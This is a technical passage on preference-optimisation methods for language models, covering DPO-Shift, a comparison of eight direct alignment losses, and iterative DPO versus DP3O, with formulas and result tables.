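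Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, point out that preference datasets contain many pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers are similar. In one example from UltraFeedback, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the main difference is that the chosen answer calls him the protagonist.

Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

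$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-f\,h(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response. The step direction becomes $g_w-f g_l$, which we can rewrite as $f(g_w-g_l)+(1-f)g_w$. This is a DPO step mixed with a little supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The table shows the first step for a pair whose gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.8.

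| $f$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.52 | −2.20 | +1.68 |
| 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.80 | +0.84 |

A lower $f$ protects the chosen response but slows the growth of the margin. Yang and colleagues prove that, over one step, both effects are proportional to $1-f$ and their signs depend on the gradients. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test pairs, the first effect had the sign that protects the chosen response in 71.4% of cases, and the second had the sign that slows the margin's growth in 81.7%.

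The change breaks DPO's derivation, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels between the two responses. It also makes the loss depend on absolute probabilities. Multiplying both probabilities by $M$ adds $(1-f)\beta\log M$ to the quantity inside the logistic function, so when $f$ is below 1, the loss falls if both responses become more likely. When $f$ is above 1, the loss falls if both become less likely, and nothing limits how far their probabilities can drop. When Yang and colleagues tried $f=1.05$, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

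With $f=0.95$, the perplexity of the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the model gave these tokens a probability of about 1 in 4.5 instead of 1 in 19. This confirms that the method works as designed, but not that the model writes better answers. On MT-Bench, 7 of the 16 settings of $f$ beat DPO with Llama 3 8B, and only 3 did with Qwen 2 7B. The best setting scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51 with Llama and 7.04 against 6.88 with Qwen, but it was picked after all 16 had been scored.

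Song and colleagues argue that a fall in the chosen response's probability is desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the model generalises well enough to move probability to better ones outside it. They show that without this generalisation, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses instead. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart using the old pairs, which don't include the responses that gain probability. If the policy regularly generates new pairs, those responses start to appear and a judge can compare them.

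### How much the choice of loss matters

Published comparisons of preference losses often do not separate the effect of the loss from differences in tuning or the training pipeline. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight losses using the same data, the same supervised fine-tuning and the same search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates.

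Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The others are pointwise, meaning they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. The score is usually the log-ratio, but SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, and ORPO and ASFT use the odds of the response. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Loss | Type | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B |
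|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 91.6 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 87.2 |

DPO and IPO score almost the same, although their losses treat confident pairs very differently. This supports the earlier suspicion that IPO's small gains in the MPO experiments came from giving it the same penalty coefficient as DPO. On ArenaHard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so individual differences within either group mean little. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, but it was not clear with a Llama 3.2 3B model trained on the same data. On the easier summarisation task, only ASFT differed clearly from the other losses.

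Tuning had a much larger effect. Adding and tuning a $\beta$ parameter raised ASFT's win rate on the summaries by 43.4 points, while the best and worst tuned losses differed by 5.4 points. ORPO originally trained on the supervised and preference losses together. Moving the supervised part to an earlier stage raised ORPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%.

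Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt up or down, which doesn't help to rank them. Such shifts leave a pairwise loss unchanged. This seemed like a weakness earlier, since it leaves absolute probabilities undetermined. It did not stop pairwise losses from performing better in these experiments, perhaps because every run started from a fine-tuned model and the hyperparameter tuning would have excluded settings that made the model drift too far.

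All eight losses used the same fixed pairs, so the study can't show whether their ranking would hold on fresh samples. It does suggest that switching between well-tuned pairwise losses is unlikely to make up for a poor data source.

### Collecting new pairs in rounds

Many developers compromise between a fixed dataset and continuous sampling. In iterative DPO, they first fit a preference model to the original pairs. They then sample several responses to each prompt in a new batch from the current policy, and pair the responses that the preference model ranks best and worst. After a round of DPO on these pairs, they sample responses from the updated policy for the next round, so the data is on-policy only at the start of each round.

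In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) asked why iterative alignment works better than offline DPO when both start from the same labels. They attribute part of the gap to the preference model. In their experiments, a separate preference model of the same size matched the true preference probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit rewards did, and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

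A likely reason is that the implicit model is too flexible. It computes its score from the probabilities of every token, while the separate model adds one linear layer that outputs a single number. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, only the implicit model memorised them.

Their offline algorithm, DP3O, uses the separate model as a teacher. If the teacher thinks a judge would prefer the chosen response with probability $\hat p$, DP3O replaces DPO's target of 1 with $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$. The factor in the gradient becomes

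$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p-\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$$

For Misty and Ash with $\hat p=2/3$ and $\beta=0.5$, training on a single label stops increasing the margin at 1.39 when $\alpha=0$ and at 3.22 when $\alpha=0.5$. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives DPO, where the margin has no limit. The teacher provides information about disagreement between judges, which a dataset with one label per pair lacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Anthropic dialogue data with Pythia 2.8B. A reward model based on Mistral-7B provided the true preferences and judged the results. Each win rate is the average of the win rates against the fine-tuned model and against the chosen responses.

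| Method | Win rate, clean labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

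With clean labels, DP3O is 4.7 points behind iterative DPO, although the abstract describes the two as comparable. DP3O closes about half of the gap between DPO and the third round of iterative DPO without generating any new responses. Fresh samples could account for the other half, but iterative DPO also trains on the best and worst of several responses, which probably differ more in quality than the original pairs. The first round of iterative DPO is weak partly because each round typically uses only a third of the prompts.

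DP3O's advantage over DPO was smaller on larger models trained with UltraFeedback. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, on Mistral-7B and 19.3%, compared with 18.2%, on Llama-3-8B. The two methods had the same MT-Bench scores.

### When old data is the better choice

The main danger of fresh samples is that the preference model's errors can build up from round to round, as the last column of flipped labels shows. With 45% of labels flipped, the preference model learned very little, and iterative DPO got worse in every round. Picking the best of several responses with a bad preference model tends to select responses that the model overrates, and the next round starts from a policy trained on them. Offline DPO also did badly, but its errors could not build up in this way.

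Logged human labels are valuable for more than the time they save, because they record what people thought of particular texts, whereas a model usually has to judge new responses sampled from the policy. The time saved still matters, since iterative DPO took almost three times as long as DPO in these small runs.

Zhao and colleagues note that off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy data improves its behaviour in the situations it reaches. If a model almost never solves a certain kind of problem, its own samples will contain few correct solutions for a judge to prefer, but a stronger model can supply them.

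The case for fresh samples is strongest when the judge is reliable and the policy has already moved far from its data. Developers who can't afford repeated sampling could generate one dataset from the starting model and have people label it. Training would remain entirely offline, and Tang and colleagues found this kind of data the most helpful to offline methods.
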